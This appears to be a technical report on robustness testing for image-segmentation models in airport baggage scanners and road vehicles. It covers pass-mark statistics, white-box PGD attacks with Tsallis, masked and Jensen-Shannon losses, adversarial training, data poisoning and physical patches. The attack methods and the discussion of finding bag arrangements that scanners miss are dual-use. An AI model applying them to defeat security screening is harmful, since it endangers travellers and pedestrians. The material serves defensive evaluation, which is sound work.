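NIST's "control of inputs" covers both rearranging a suitcase and editing the pixels of its scan, but a tester has to separate the two. A traveller chooses the objects and the scanner produces the pixels, so only someone with access to the equipment or the data link can change each pixel precisely. The specification should state which parts of the chain it assumes to be safe. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) does this for image compression. It assumes that an attacker may alter the input image but that a trusted party handles the compressed data afterwards,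 which rules out tampering in transit.

How practical a query attack is also depends on the setting. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) studies attackers who see the model's confidence score after each attempt, and notes that even they face obstacles, because image compression can erase small changes and a long run of queries can alert the provider. A traveller sees no score and learns at most whether staff took the bag aside. At one bag per trip, 1,000 queries would take 1,000 trips. Someone with private use of the same scanner and software would not have this limit.

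With a promptable model, the attacker may not know where the user will click. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this protects SAM. When they prepared an attack for one click and the user clicked elsewhere, the mask from the attacked image still had an average IoU of 0.42 with the mask from the clean image. Preparing the attack for 400 clicks at once lowered the average to 0.10. A specification shouldn't count a secret prompt as much of a safeguard.

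Vassilev and colleagues consider tampering with training data difficult in practice, but they list real cases involving a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. In all three, attackers exploited the fact that the system kept updating after release. The detection layer at Maastricht can also keep learning, so it is worth testing for this kind of tampering. If the tampering plants a backdoor, the attacker must usually also put the trigger in front of the camera or scanner later, so the test has to include access to both the training data and the scene being imaged.

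### Choosing the pass mark

The pass mark should be a miss rate per object for the dangerous class, such as the share of knives that the system fails to find, because mIoU barely changes when a model misses one pedestrian in fifty. The definition of a miss should depend on the decision made from the mask. If a scanner raises an alarm only for regions above a certain size, a knife is missed when the mask covers just one corner of it and triggers no alarm. The knife is found if the mask triggers the alarm, even if the mask is in three pieces and its IoU is poor.

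Vassilev and colleagues deliberately recommend no level of acceptable risk, because it depends so heavily on the use. The operator has to choose one, within any minimum standard that a regulator sets. A simple formula turns that choice into a miss rate:

highest acceptable miss rate = T / (N × q)

T is the number of harmful events per year that the operator will tolerate, N is the number of dangerous objects the system encounters per year, and q is the chance that all the other safeguards fail after the software misses an object.

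Suppose travellers bring 200 prohibited weapons a year to an airport's cabin-baggage lanes, nearly all of them by mistake, and the operator will tolerate one getting through. If officers view only the images that raise an alarm, and there is no later check, q is 1 and the limit is 1 / 200, or 0.5%. If officers view every image and catch 80% of the weapons that the software misses, q falls to 0.2 and the limit rises to 2.5%. The 80% must be measured on weapons that the software missed, because officers and software may struggle with the same cluttered bags, in which case a figure from ordinary bags would understate q.

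For the most serious harms, the formula can give a limit too low for testing to confirm. Showing a miss rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a miss. The operator would need to add safeguards, and evidence that they work, until q is small enough to raise the limit to one that testing can confirm.

The specification also needs a cap on false alarms, as the Livermore prototype's did. Otherwise a model that flagged every bag would pass.

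### What 300 clean trials show

If a model misses a share p of weapons, the chance that it finds all of 300 independent ones is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, and it is lower for any higher p. After 300 trials without a miss, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is approximately 3 / n.

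The minimum for a 1% limit is 299 trials if the model misses nothing, 473 if it misses one object and 628 if it misses two. With no misses, a 0.5% limit takes 598 trials and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. The tester must fix the number of trials in advance, because adding trials after a miss until the total looks good enough gives weaker evidence than running the same number as planned.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the tester scans 30 knives ten times each, and whether the model finds a knife depends only on which knife it is. The 300 scans then amount to 30 trials, and finding every knife shows only that the miss rate is below about 9.5%. Successive frames of one pedestrian have the same problem.

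The bound also assumes that future weapons will be arranged in the same way as the test weapons, which fails when a smuggler looks for an arrangement that the model misses. Suppose one arrangement in 2,000 defeats the model. A test of 300 random arrangements has an 86% chance of finding no failures. An attacker who tries 2,000 random arrangements on a copy of the system has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every time. An attacker who used near misses to guide the search would probably find one sooner.

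### Reporting the result of a search

Against such an opponent, testers can report the worst result they found, along with the limits on the attack, the effort they spent and the access they had. Here is an invented example: "Using permitted items, a similar public model and 20 working days, the team found an arrangement that got through in 12 of 20 rebuilt bags." This result is a minimum, because a better attacker might do more damage, whereas the 300-trial bound is a maximum for the average miss rate when nobody is searching for weaknesses.

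Testers have often thought a model was strong when the attack was just weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used better-designed attacks to circumvent seven of nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that progress has been slow even against small changes to an image, partly because evaluations lack rigour. *Auto-ART* (2026) warns that new attacks routinely get past test suites that once seemed sufficient. A test result therefore needs to include its date as well as a description of the attack.

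A graph of misses against effort helps a reader judge whether the testers searched long enough. If the curve is still rising when time runs out, they stopped too early. If testers try several attacks, they should count an object as missed when any one attack succeeds. Three attacks that each make the model miss 2% of weapons could together make it miss 6%, if each works on different weapons.

Once the search is over, the team can use ordinary statistics again. It can rebuild the best arrangement it found in fresh bags and count the misses. If the system finds the weapon in all of 59 independent rebuilds, the team can be 95% confident that the arrangement gets through less than 5% of the time. The figure applies only to that arrangement.

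### The dispute over full access

Some researchers object that white-box tests assume more access than most real attackers have. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, call white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems because companies guard their weights. They add that providers can limit queries, which leaves transfer attacks as the most realistic threat. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues similarly that outsiders attacking network intrusion detection software have neither the model's gradients nor any way to query it, and that costly defences against gradient-based attacks bring little return.

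In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue from evidence of real attacks that attackers use simple tactics. In a case study summarised in NIST's taxonomy, they identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The taxonomy also reports that an identity-checking service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in six months, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

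This is good evidence that simple attacks are common, and a specification that omits them is a poor one. It is weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are absent, because the phishing sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about and so excluded any attack that produced a confident wrong answer. Someone planning to bring down an aircraft may also put in more effort than someone running a phishing site.

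Keeping a model's weights secret is a weak safeguard. Kerckhoffs's principle, from cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A segmentation model has no key that the operator can change after a leak, and retraining it may not remove the weakness. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* uses this principle to criticise an earlier study whose attacker knew nothing of the defence, arguing that the designs of standard compression software are public. This argument applies directly to a product that runs a public segmentation model, but less clearly to a proprietary scanner.

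Weights can also leak through an employee, a stolen device or a supplier. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers building a working imitation of a model from its answers, and recovering simple networks from a chip's electromagnetic signals. They caution that well-resourced attackers can get around limits on queries. An attacker with a similar public model may not need the weights, because attacks made for one model can work on another.

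Secrecy does have some value. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a provider can gain security by hiding the fact that its model is hardened against attack. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, some of them hardened, and compared attacks prepared on hardened models with attacks prepared on ordinary ones. Against ordinary targets, attacks prepared on ordinary models cut accuracy by more than attacks prepared on even the most effective hardened model. The difference averaged 49 percentage points on a set of small images and 25 points on a set of larger ones. Against hardened targets, attacks prepared on even the least effective hardened model did more damage than those prepared on ordinary models, by an average of about 5 and 2 points respectively. The study also found that tests using only ordinary models could understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.7. These figures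 may not hold for segmentation.

The sceptics have a stronger point about what attackers can change. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) observes that researchers usually call a network robust if it classifies enough altered test images correctly, and that it is unclear how this applies to deployed vision systems. A smuggler who has stolen the weights of a baggage scanner's model still can't edit the scan. A more informative test would give the team the weights but let it change only the contents of the bag. The result should count towards the pass mark for products in public hands, while for closely guarded systems it can show how much their security depends on keeping the weights secret.

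### Two specifications

The table fills in a specification for each of two systems. Its numbers are illustrations and come from no standard.

The scanner uses the 0.5% limit from the airport example. Its limit under attack is 5%, on the assumption that a smuggler who expects to be caught 19 times out of 20 will be deterred. An operator who fears attackers willing to accept those odds should set a lower limit.

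For the vehicle, suppose a fleet must brake for 100,000 pedestrians a year. The operator sets a limit of one collision a year from missed masks, and a separate radar system stops the car in 99% of the cases the camera software misses. The highest acceptable miss rate is then 1 / (100,000 × 0.01), or 0.1%. Without the radar, it would be 0.001%, which would take about 300,000 trials without a miss to confirm.

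A car braking firmly from 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, and it travels another 7 metres during half a second of processing. The specification requires a mask by 30 metres to leave a margin. The car's limit under attack is stricter than the scanner's because a poster beside a road can affect every car that passes.

| | Cabin-baggage scanner, alarm-only viewing | Road vehicle in town, up to 50 km/h |
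|---|---|---|
| Harm | A weapon reaches the cabin | The car hits a pedestrian |
| Mask error | Knife or firearm erased, or its mask too small to raise an alarm | Pedestrian erased, or labelled as something the car ignores |
| What the attacker can change | The choice and arrangement of permitted items in the bag | One item up to 60 cm across, on clothing or beside the road |
| What the test assumes is safe | The scanner, the data link and the training data | The camera, the car's software and the training data |
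| Access that counts towards the pass mark | Placing objects; a similar public model | Placing objects; a similar public model; the deployed weights |
| Access for information only | The deployed weights | None |
| Effort | Four people for 20 working days | Four people for 20 working days |
| Definition of a miss | No alarm for the weapon | No obstacle mask by 30 m, or a later gap of more than 0.3 seconds |
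| Other safeguards | None (q = 1) | Radar braking (q = 0.01) |
| Pass mark without an attacker | Below 0.5%: no misses in 598 trials with knives and 598 with firearms | Below 0.1%: no misses in 2,995 encounters |
| Pass mark under attack | Below 5% for each arrangement found: no misses in 59 rebuilt bags | Below 1% for each item found: no misses in 300 approaches |
| Cap on false alarms | 10% of harmless bags | One needless hard stop per 10,000 km |
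| When to repeat the test | After a change to the model, scanner or trays | After a change to the model or cameras |

The team should run the vehicle's 300 approaches in the worst conditions it can find within the car's permitted use. *AdvScene* (2026) offers a suitable method. It keeps an adversarial patch fixed in a scene and varies the distance, viewing angle, camera position and surroundings. An average over all those views could hide one street corner where the patch works nearly every time.

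Neither specification covers tampering with the training data, so each system needs a separate test for it. If the team with the scanner's weights finds an arrangement that gets through, the scanner doesn't automatically fail the test, but the airport knows that its security depends on keeping those weights secret. The airport could ask the vendor for a fix and plan to have officers view every image if the weights leak.

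## Testing against small image changes with full access to the model

A team that has the deployed weights can begin with a digital test, changing every pixel of stored images slightly and measuring how the masks change. A traveller can't edit a scan, so the miss rate from this test doesn't predict how often smugglers will succeed. But the test is quick, and a model that fails it has weaknesses worth looking for in physical tests. The test has been unreliable when run carelessly. Several models that passed early versions failed completely once researchers improved the attack.

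### How the search works

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, which is a number that rises as the model's output gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows, for every brightness value in the image, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss. One step is:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

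1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. Run the model on the current image x⁽ᵗ⁾ and compute the loss L by comparing the output with the correct labels y.
3. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient ∇L.
4. Move every brightness value by the step size α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
5. Apply the projection Π, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value.
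6. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 120, with a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing up, the pixel reaches 128 after four steps and stays there. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel's brightness falls again.

Very small changes to an image can make ordinary models fail. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) shows a street image in which a change of at most 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1, made a model mislabel 99% of the pixels. That is about a quarter of one brightness level, so saving the image in the usual 8-bit format would round the change away. Tests limited to changes below half a level therefore measure a model's sensitivity, not its resistance to attacks that could survive in an ordinary image file. The format can store a change of one full level, however,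 and in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023), changes of up to that size (1/255) cut an ordinary model's mIoU from 77.2% to 0.6%.

It is still harder to find a change that ruins a whole mask than one that changes a single label, partly because each brightness value affects the labels of many pixels, so a change that makes one label wrong can make another right again. Segmentation models also use a pixel's surroundings to label it, and Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* that this context smooths out the effect of an attack. According to Matyasko and colleagues, early tests simply reused the methods for classifiers and gave the mistaken impression that segmentation models were naturally more robust.

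### Why the usual loss misdirects the search

Those early tests used cross-entropy, the loss that developers normally use for training. The cross-entropy at a pixel is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class, and the attack adds up this loss over all pixels. The gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, which acts as the pixel's weight in the search.

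That weight is largest at pixels the attack has already caused the model to misclassify. A misclassified pixel with p = 0.01 has a weight of 0.99, about 20 times the weight of 0.05 at a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.95. Suppose that raising one brightness value would weaken the correct label at the correctly classified pixel but strengthen it by the same amount at the misclassified one. PGD lowers the value because the misclassified pixel has the larger weight. This moves that pixel slightly further from its correct label and leaves the other pixel correctly classified.

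Matyasko and colleagues replace cross-entropy with a family of losses called Tsallis cross-entropy, which has an adjustable parameter q:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

This multiplies each pixel's weight by p^(1−q). As q approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 0, the loss is 1 − p and the weight is p(1 − p). The lost pixel then has a weight of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and the safe one 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the safe pixel counts almost five times as much. The weight is greatest at p = (1 − q) / (2 − q), which is 0.5 for q = 0 and 0.75 for q = −2. Lowering q therefore shifts the attack toward pixels where the model is more confident.

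The table lists this weight for several losses. Only comparisons within a row matter, because PGD uses just the sign of the total.

| Loss | Lost pixel (p = 0.01) | Uncertain pixel, still correct (p = 0.50) | Safe pixel (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.023 | 0.137 | 0.017 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.000001 | 0.063 | 0.043 |
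| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Other attacks correct the same fault in different ways. SegPGD, from 2022, weights correctly and incorrectly classified pixels separately, starting with only the correct ones and gradually adding the others. CosPGD weights each pixel by how closely the model's current output for it resembles the original output, so pixels whose output has already changed a lot count for less.

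Croce and colleagues proposed the Jensen-Shannon and masked losses. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct label, and it has an upper limit. It gives the lost and safe pixels in the table almost equal weight, and a lost pixel's weight approaches zero only as p falls further. Masked cross-entropy ignores every pixel the model already misclassifies, but an ignored pixel may return to its correct label, re-enter the calculation, and then flip again.

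Neither loss is always better. On a model that Croce and colleagues had trained to resist attack, the Jensen-Shannon loss did slightly more damage at a budget of 4/255, leaving 88.7% of pixels correct, compared with 89.2% for the masked loss. At 12/255 the masked loss was clearly stronger, leaving 31.5% correct, compared with 38.6% for Jensen-Shannon. Croce and colleagues suspect that a large budget makes pixels wrong by such a wide margin that they rarely become correct again, which removes the main drawback of masking.

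Their third loss, the balanced masked loss, is designed to lower mIoU. IoU can't exceed the share of a class's pixels that the model gets right, because false positives only make its denominator larger. An attack can therefore lower mIoU by reducing that share in every class. The balanced masked loss does this by dividing each pixel's weight by the number of pixels its class has in the training images, so rare classes count for more. At 12/255 it left more pixels correct than the plain masked loss (36.9%), but mIoU was lower, at 6.7% against 10.3%. In a baggage scan, where weapons occupy very few pixels, some weighting of this kind seems essential.

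### Claims that stronger tests overturned

The best-known early attempt to harden segmentation models was DDC-AT, published in 2021. It trained a model on batches in which half the images had been attacked. The resulting model performed almost as well as an ordinary one on clean images and seemed to keep much of that performance under attack.

Halmosi and Jelasity retested it on Cityscapes with a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. Its mIoU was 71.7% on clean images, 28.7% after six steps of PGD and 14.3% after 120 steps. A different 120-step attack reduced it to 0.5%. This attack combined the usual loss with a second goal of pushing the network's internal description of the image towards a random one.

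The six-step test also ranked the models wrongly. A model trained only on attacked images scored 19.0% on it, well below DDC-AT, but kept 10.1% after the worst of all the attacks. Halmosi and Jelasity hypothesize that the cause is gradient obfuscation, in which training makes the gradients misleading without removing the weakness.

Croce and colleagues then combined their three losses into a standard test, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). SEA runs 300 steps with each loss and, for each image, keeps the attack that does the most damage. The budget shrinks during each run. For a final budget of 8/255, SEA runs 90 steps at 16/255, 90 at 12/255 and 120 at 8/255, and after each reduction it brings the image back within the new limit. In nearly every case, this did more damage than 300 steps at a fixed budget or three random starts of 100 steps each.

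The largest re-evaluation is *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024). It tested each of 22 hardened models with ten attacks at 8/255 and kept the worst result for each image. Every model trained on batches in which half the images were attacked scored close to zero. The table compares weaker and stronger tests from these studies. PASCAL VOC contains everyday photographs with 20 object classes, and ADE20K is a harder set with 150 classes.

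| Model | Budget | mIoU, no attack | mIoU, weaker test | mIoU, stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, Cityscapes | about 8/255 | 71.7% | 28.7% (PGD, 6 steps) | 0.5% (worst of five, Halmosi and Jelasity) |
| SegPGD-AT, PASCAL VOC | 8/255 | 74.5% | 17.0% (SegPGD, 100 steps) | 0.02% (worst of ten on a retrained copy, Halmosi and colleagues) |
| Model trained with a two-step attack, ADE20K | 0.5/255 | 36.4% | 12.2% (SegPGD, 300 steps) | 5.1% (SEA, Croce and colleagues) |
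| Croce and colleagues' hardened model, PASCAL VOC | 8/255 | 75.9% | 41.4% (SegPGD, 300 steps) | 34.6% (SEA) |
| The same model | 12/255 | 75.9% | 15.8% (SegPGD, 300 steps) | 5.5% (SEA) |

The SegPGD-AT comparison is the least exact. The original weights weren't public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own version from the published code, and it scored only 51.6% on clean images. The DDC-AT result is more reliable because Halmosi and colleagues tested the weights its developers had released.

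Testing with only one attack can make a vulnerable model look robust. One DDC-AT model had an mIoU, averaged image by image, of 49.6% on clean Cityscapes images. The least effective of the ten attacks lowered this only to 45.3%, while the most effective lowered it to 0.6%.

Better losses explain only part of the improvement. On Croce and colleagues' hardened model at 12/255, their version of CosPGD left 56.6% of pixels correct, while SEA left 28.1%. Matyasko and colleagues ran CosPGD on what appears to be the same model, with automatic step sizes and the shrinking budget, and it left 34.6% correct, so most of the gap came from how the search was run.

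The comparison of losses in the TsallisPGD paper is unusually fair because every attack used the same search method, 300 steps and one random start. The paper's own attack, TsallisPGD, moves q steadily from −2 to 1. The researchers chose this schedule from six candidates on separate validation images and then kept it fixed. Across seven models with three budgets each, TsallisPGD had the best average rank on both measures. It was best or tied for best in 16 of 21 settings for pixel accuracy and in 13 of 21 for mIoU.

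TsallisPGD usually leads by a small margin. On the hardened PASCAL VOC model at 12/255, it left an mIoU of 9.7%, compared with 10.1% for the plain masked loss and 23.2% for ordinary cross-entropy. On a DDC-AT model for Cityscapes at 1/255, it was weaker than CosPGD and the two losses by Croce and colleagues that Matyasko and colleagues tried. It also doesn't replace an ensemble, since SEA, with three times as many steps, had reached 5.5% on the PASCAL VOC model. TsallisPGD is a good addition to a set of attacks, and a test that still relies on plain cross-entropy is out of date.

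### Whether small objects are easier to erase

Croce and colleagues' hardened models did much better than the others in the ten-attack test. Croce's group had reported an mIoU of 34.6% at 8/255 for the smaller of its two models on PASCAL VOC. Halmosi and colleagues measured 32.8%, using more attacks and slightly different image preparation. The close agreement between the two groups is good evidence that the figure is sound.

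But that figure pools pixels over the whole test set, so large objects dominate it. When Halmosi and colleagues computed mIoU for each image and averaged the results, the same model's score fell from 74.1% on clean images to 13.2% under attack. They conclude that the model is robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. In their example of two bird photographs, the attack removes the small birds from the model's segmentation but leaves much of the large one.

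The conclusion is plausible, but they report no miss rates by object size, which would measure it directly. Part of the drop could come from how absent classes are scored. If the attack makes the model label a few pixels in a picture of a bird as "sheep", the sheep class may get an IoU of 0 for that image, even if the model still finds the bird. The pattern also varies between models. A model with a different architecture, trained only on attacked images, scored 13.3% image by image and 5.9% pooled. Croce and colleagues' model was therefore no worse than this one when scored by image, and its advantage was in the pooled score, which depends mostly on large objects.

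There are independent reasons to expect the effect. Training averages the loss over pixels, so a knife covering 2,000 of a million pixels contributes 0.2% of the loss, and protecting it barely reduces the total. Song and colleagues found that attacks aimed only at foreground objects did more damage than attacks aimed at the whole image. In PASCAL VOC, 74% of pixels are background, and one model trained entirely on attacked images classified 46% of all pixels correctly under attack but only 9% of object pixels.

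A tester should assume that the model misses weapons and pedestrians more often than a pooled score implies, until the miss rates for those classes show otherwise. A pedestrian 60 metres away covers about a quarter as many pixels as one at 30 metres, and the car needs the mask while the pedestrian is still far away, so the results should list misses separately by size range.

### Training on attacked images

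Adversarial training is the main practical defence against these attacks. At each training step, the developer attacks the current version of the model and then adjusts the weights so that it does better on the attacked images. In symbols, the aim is to find weights θ that achieve:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

Training solves the outer minimization, using an attack to approximate the inner maximum. An attack of k steps makes training take about k + 1 times as much computation, so developers use only a few steps. However, training against a weak attack may do little to make the model robust. Croce and colleagues trained models on PASCAL VOC for 50 passes through the data. The model trained with a two-step attack had an mIoU of 0.1% at 4/255, compared with 59.0% for the one trained with five steps.

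They improved on this by starting from an image classifier that had already gone through adversarial training. Under the same five-step attack, mIoU rose to 64.9% at 4/255 and 34.6% at 8/255. Clean mIoU was 75.2%, slightly below the 77.2% for ordinary training in their comparison of attacks. But the protection weakens quickly when image changes exceed the 4/255 limit used in training, and at three times that limit mIoU was 5.5%.

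The loss of clean performance is often larger. Song and colleagues' method, EroSeg-AT, trains on an attack that starts with the correctly classified pixels with the lowest confidence. It first targets those below 0.8, then raises the threshold towards 1, reaching 0.91 after one step and 0.96 after two. This is meant to spread errors from these pixels to their more confident neighbours. TsallisPGD works in nearly the opposite order, starting with confident pixels. Neither study compared the two attacks.

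The table shows mIoU for one architecture, DeepLabv3. Both kinds of adversarial training used seven-step attacks and a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, ordinary | 76.2% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| PASCAL VOC, trained with PGD | 65.8% | 38.0% | 25.1% |
| PASCAL VOC, EroSeg-AT | 71.5% | 39.9% | 26.6% |
| Cityscapes, ordinary | 60.1% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
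| Cityscapes, trained with PGD | 46.7% | 30.6% | 21.9% |
| Cityscapes, EroSeg-AT | 50.9% | 33.1% | 25.4% |

EroSeg-AT's clearest advantage over plain PGD training is that it loses less performance on clean images. It still scores about 5 points lower on PASCAL VOC and 9 lower on Cityscapes than ordinary training. An operator would have to check how this loss affects the number of pedestrians missed, because it applies to every journey, whether or not anyone attacks the system.

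The scores under attack are probably too high. On PASCAL VOC, EroSeg-AT's mIoU fell by a third when the attack went from 10 steps to 20, so the search for damaging changes was far from finished. Song and colleagues tested the trained models with only one other attack, CW. Their training objective also combines clean and attacked images. The models that scored near zero in the ten-attack test were trained on a similar mix, with half of each batch attacked. EroSeg-AT may do better than those models, but showing that would take a test as strong as SEA.

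### Medical scans

The same attacks work on medical images. Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021), in *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image classifiers, to 3D scans. They used the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection of ten tasks in outlining organs and tumours. Their own network withstood the attacks much better than the leading alternatives of the time. The experiment predates SegPGD, SEA and TsallisPGD, so a test today might lower the network's scores too.

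A budget such as 8/255 can allow changes of very different sizes in a CT scan, depending on how the software rescales the scan before passing it to the network. CT values are in Hounsfield units, where water is 0 and air is −1,000. If the software maps a range of 400 units onto the scale from 0 to 1, then 8/255 is about 13 units, which is similar to the noise in many scans. If it maps 4,000 units, the same budget is about 125 units, which is most of the difference between fat and muscle. Testers of medical and baggage scanners should therefore state the budget in the scanner's own units.

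### A protocol for the white-box test

The team can use the same procedure for photographs, street scenes and scans. Its main purpose is to keep them from concluding that a model is robust just because their search for small image changes that cause errors failed.

1. **Attack the system as it will run.** Include the resizing, any division into tiles and the final decision rule. Halmosi and colleagues found that earlier studies had averaged each prediction with that of a mirrored copy on clean images but not on attacked ones. This raised the clean scores and made the two sets of results harder to compare.

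2. **Use several losses.** A reasonable set is masked cross-entropy, its balanced version, Jensen-Shannon and Tsallis. The team should add an attack on the network's internal features, since one of those exposed DDC-AT, and a loss restricted to the pixels of the weapon, pedestrian or tumour. For a false alarm, the loss should instead reward the chosen wrong label.

3. **Run each loss for at least 300 steps, with a shrinking budget.** Croce and colleagues gained only about 0.1 of a point by going from 300 steps to 500 on one of their models. Another model may need more, so the team should repeat part of the test with twice as many steps.

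4. **Repeat from several random starting points.** If an attack hides a particular knife from 30% of starting points, one attempt has a 30% chance of finding the failure and five independent attempts have an 83% chance. Restarts should come on top of the long runs, because splitting 300 steps into three short runs generally made the attack weaker.

5. **Keep the worst case.** For missed objects, each starting point simply counts as another attack. For mIoU the calculation is more awkward, because the score pools all images and the worst attack for one image depends on the choices made for the others. Croce and colleagues swap attacks image by image until the total stops falling.

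6. **Adapt the attack to every defence.** If the system filters its input, the gradient calculation must include the filter. If the filter has no usable gradient, as with some compression, the attack can apply it when running the model and treat it as absent when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attack should average the gradient over many runs. If a detector looks for altered images, the attack has to fool the detector and the segmentation model together.

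7. **Test a range of budgets.** A curve of missed objects from 1/255 to 16/255 shows where protection ends, which a single figure at the training budget can't.

The test takes a manageable amount of computation. Running four losses with 300 steps and three starting points takes 3,600 passes through the model for each image. For the 598 weapon images in the scanner's specification, that is about 2.2 million passes, or about 60 hours at ten passes a second, though large 3D scans take longer.

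Several signs suggest that a test was too weak. The clearest is a score that is still falling when the attack runs out of steps, as with EroSeg-AT. Another is a large difference between attacks, like the drop from 14.3% to 0.5% for DDC-AT, because an untried attack might do even more damage. A result is also suspect if the model withstands the attack used in its training much better than other attacks, or if it seems robust but loses no accuracy on clean images. Halmosi and Jelasity treat high clean accuracy as a warning sign, though Croce and colleagues' best models show that it doesn't prove a test was bad.

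The team can check the attack by raising its budget. With a large enough budget, the attack can turn any image into something else, so the score should fall to nearly zero. If it levels off, the gradients are probably a poor guide for the attack. The same is likely if random noise lowers the score as much as PGD does, or if images prepared on another model lower it more than an attack with full access. SEA is vulnerable to this problem because all its attacks rely on gradients, as Croce and colleagues acknowledge. If any of these signs appears, the team should add an attack that uses only the model's outputs and hold back the robustness score until the results agree.

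## Testing with patches, physical objects and poor viewing conditions

A poster beside a road reaches a car's segmentation model only through the camera, so its effect depends on the printing, the light, the distance, the lens and the sensor. A fine pattern that fools a model on a screen may blur into grey at 30 metres. But a poster needn't resemble the wall behind it, so the limit of 8/255 no longer applies, and the attacker can use any colour that a printer can produce.

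*On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to test physical objects. Someone who can already edit the digital images inside a car can probably do more harm by attacking the rest of its software than by fooling the segmentation model.

### Bad weather and cluttered bags

Before making any patches, the team should measure the model's error rate in rain, fog, low sun, motion blur and sensor noise. If the model misses 3% of pedestrians in heavy rain, the car fails its 0.1% limit even without an attack. The team will also need these measurements later to separate errors caused by a poster from errors caused by the weather.

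The cheapest method is to add computed noise, blur or snow to stored images at several strengths. These tests are easy to repeat, but they leave out many effects of real weather, such as slush on the lens and pedestrians in thick coats, so the team also needs real recordings made in bad conditions.

Poor conditions often affect only part of an image, as when the sun dazzles one corner of the lens. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, tested 14 models on Cityscapes images with about half of each image altered. They divided the images into squares of 256 by 256 pixels, altered each square with a probability of one half, and computed two scores:

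accuracy inside = correctly labelled altered pixels / all altered pixels

accuracy outside = correctly labelled unaltered pixels / all unaltered pixels

The first score shows how well the model labels a damaged region, perhaps by using the surrounding pixels. The second shows whether the damage also causes errors in intact parts of the image. A single score would not separate these effects. If half the pixels are altered, an overall accuracy of 60% could mean 40% inside the altered region and 80% outside it, or 60% in both.

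The table gives results at the highest of five strengths. SegFormer is a transformer, a network in which every part of the image can influence every other part through attention. The other three are mainly convolutional networks, which build their description of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels.

| Model | Unaltered images | Noise: inside | Noise: outside | Snow: inside | Snow: outside |
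|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9% | 42.2% | 77.7% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| BiSeNet (ResNet-101) | 82.3% | 22.4% | 70.7% | 19.8% | 68.2% |
| DDRNet-23 | 83.2% | 13.7% | 59.8% | 18.5% | 65.1% |
| DeepLabv3 (ResNet) | 80.6% | 16.3% | 58.1% | 22.3% | 66.1% |

DDRNet-23 has the best score of the four on unaltered images and the worst inside the noisy squares, so a ranking from unaltered images is a poor guide to performance in bad conditions. The two SegFormer models limited the spread of the damage better than the other models in the benchmark. They had no advantage inside the snowy squares, where none of the 14 models scored above 25.2%. SegFormer is the only transformer family in the benchmark, so the results may not hold for transformers in general.

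For a baggage scanner, the equivalent baseline covers crowded bags, unusual orientations, threats that other items partly hide, and threats the model has never seen. STCray, a dataset released in 2025 with a screening model called *STING-BEE*, was designed to include some of these conditions. It has 46,642 X-ray scans covering 21 categories of threat, with items concealed in deliberately varied ways. It also includes 3D-printed firearms, which can look quite different from factory-made ones in an X-ray image.

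If developers train on those firearms, they can no longer use that category to test how their model handles an unfamiliar weapon. They should therefore keep at least one kind of threat out of the training data and report the model's miss rate on it separately.

### Optimising a patch over many views

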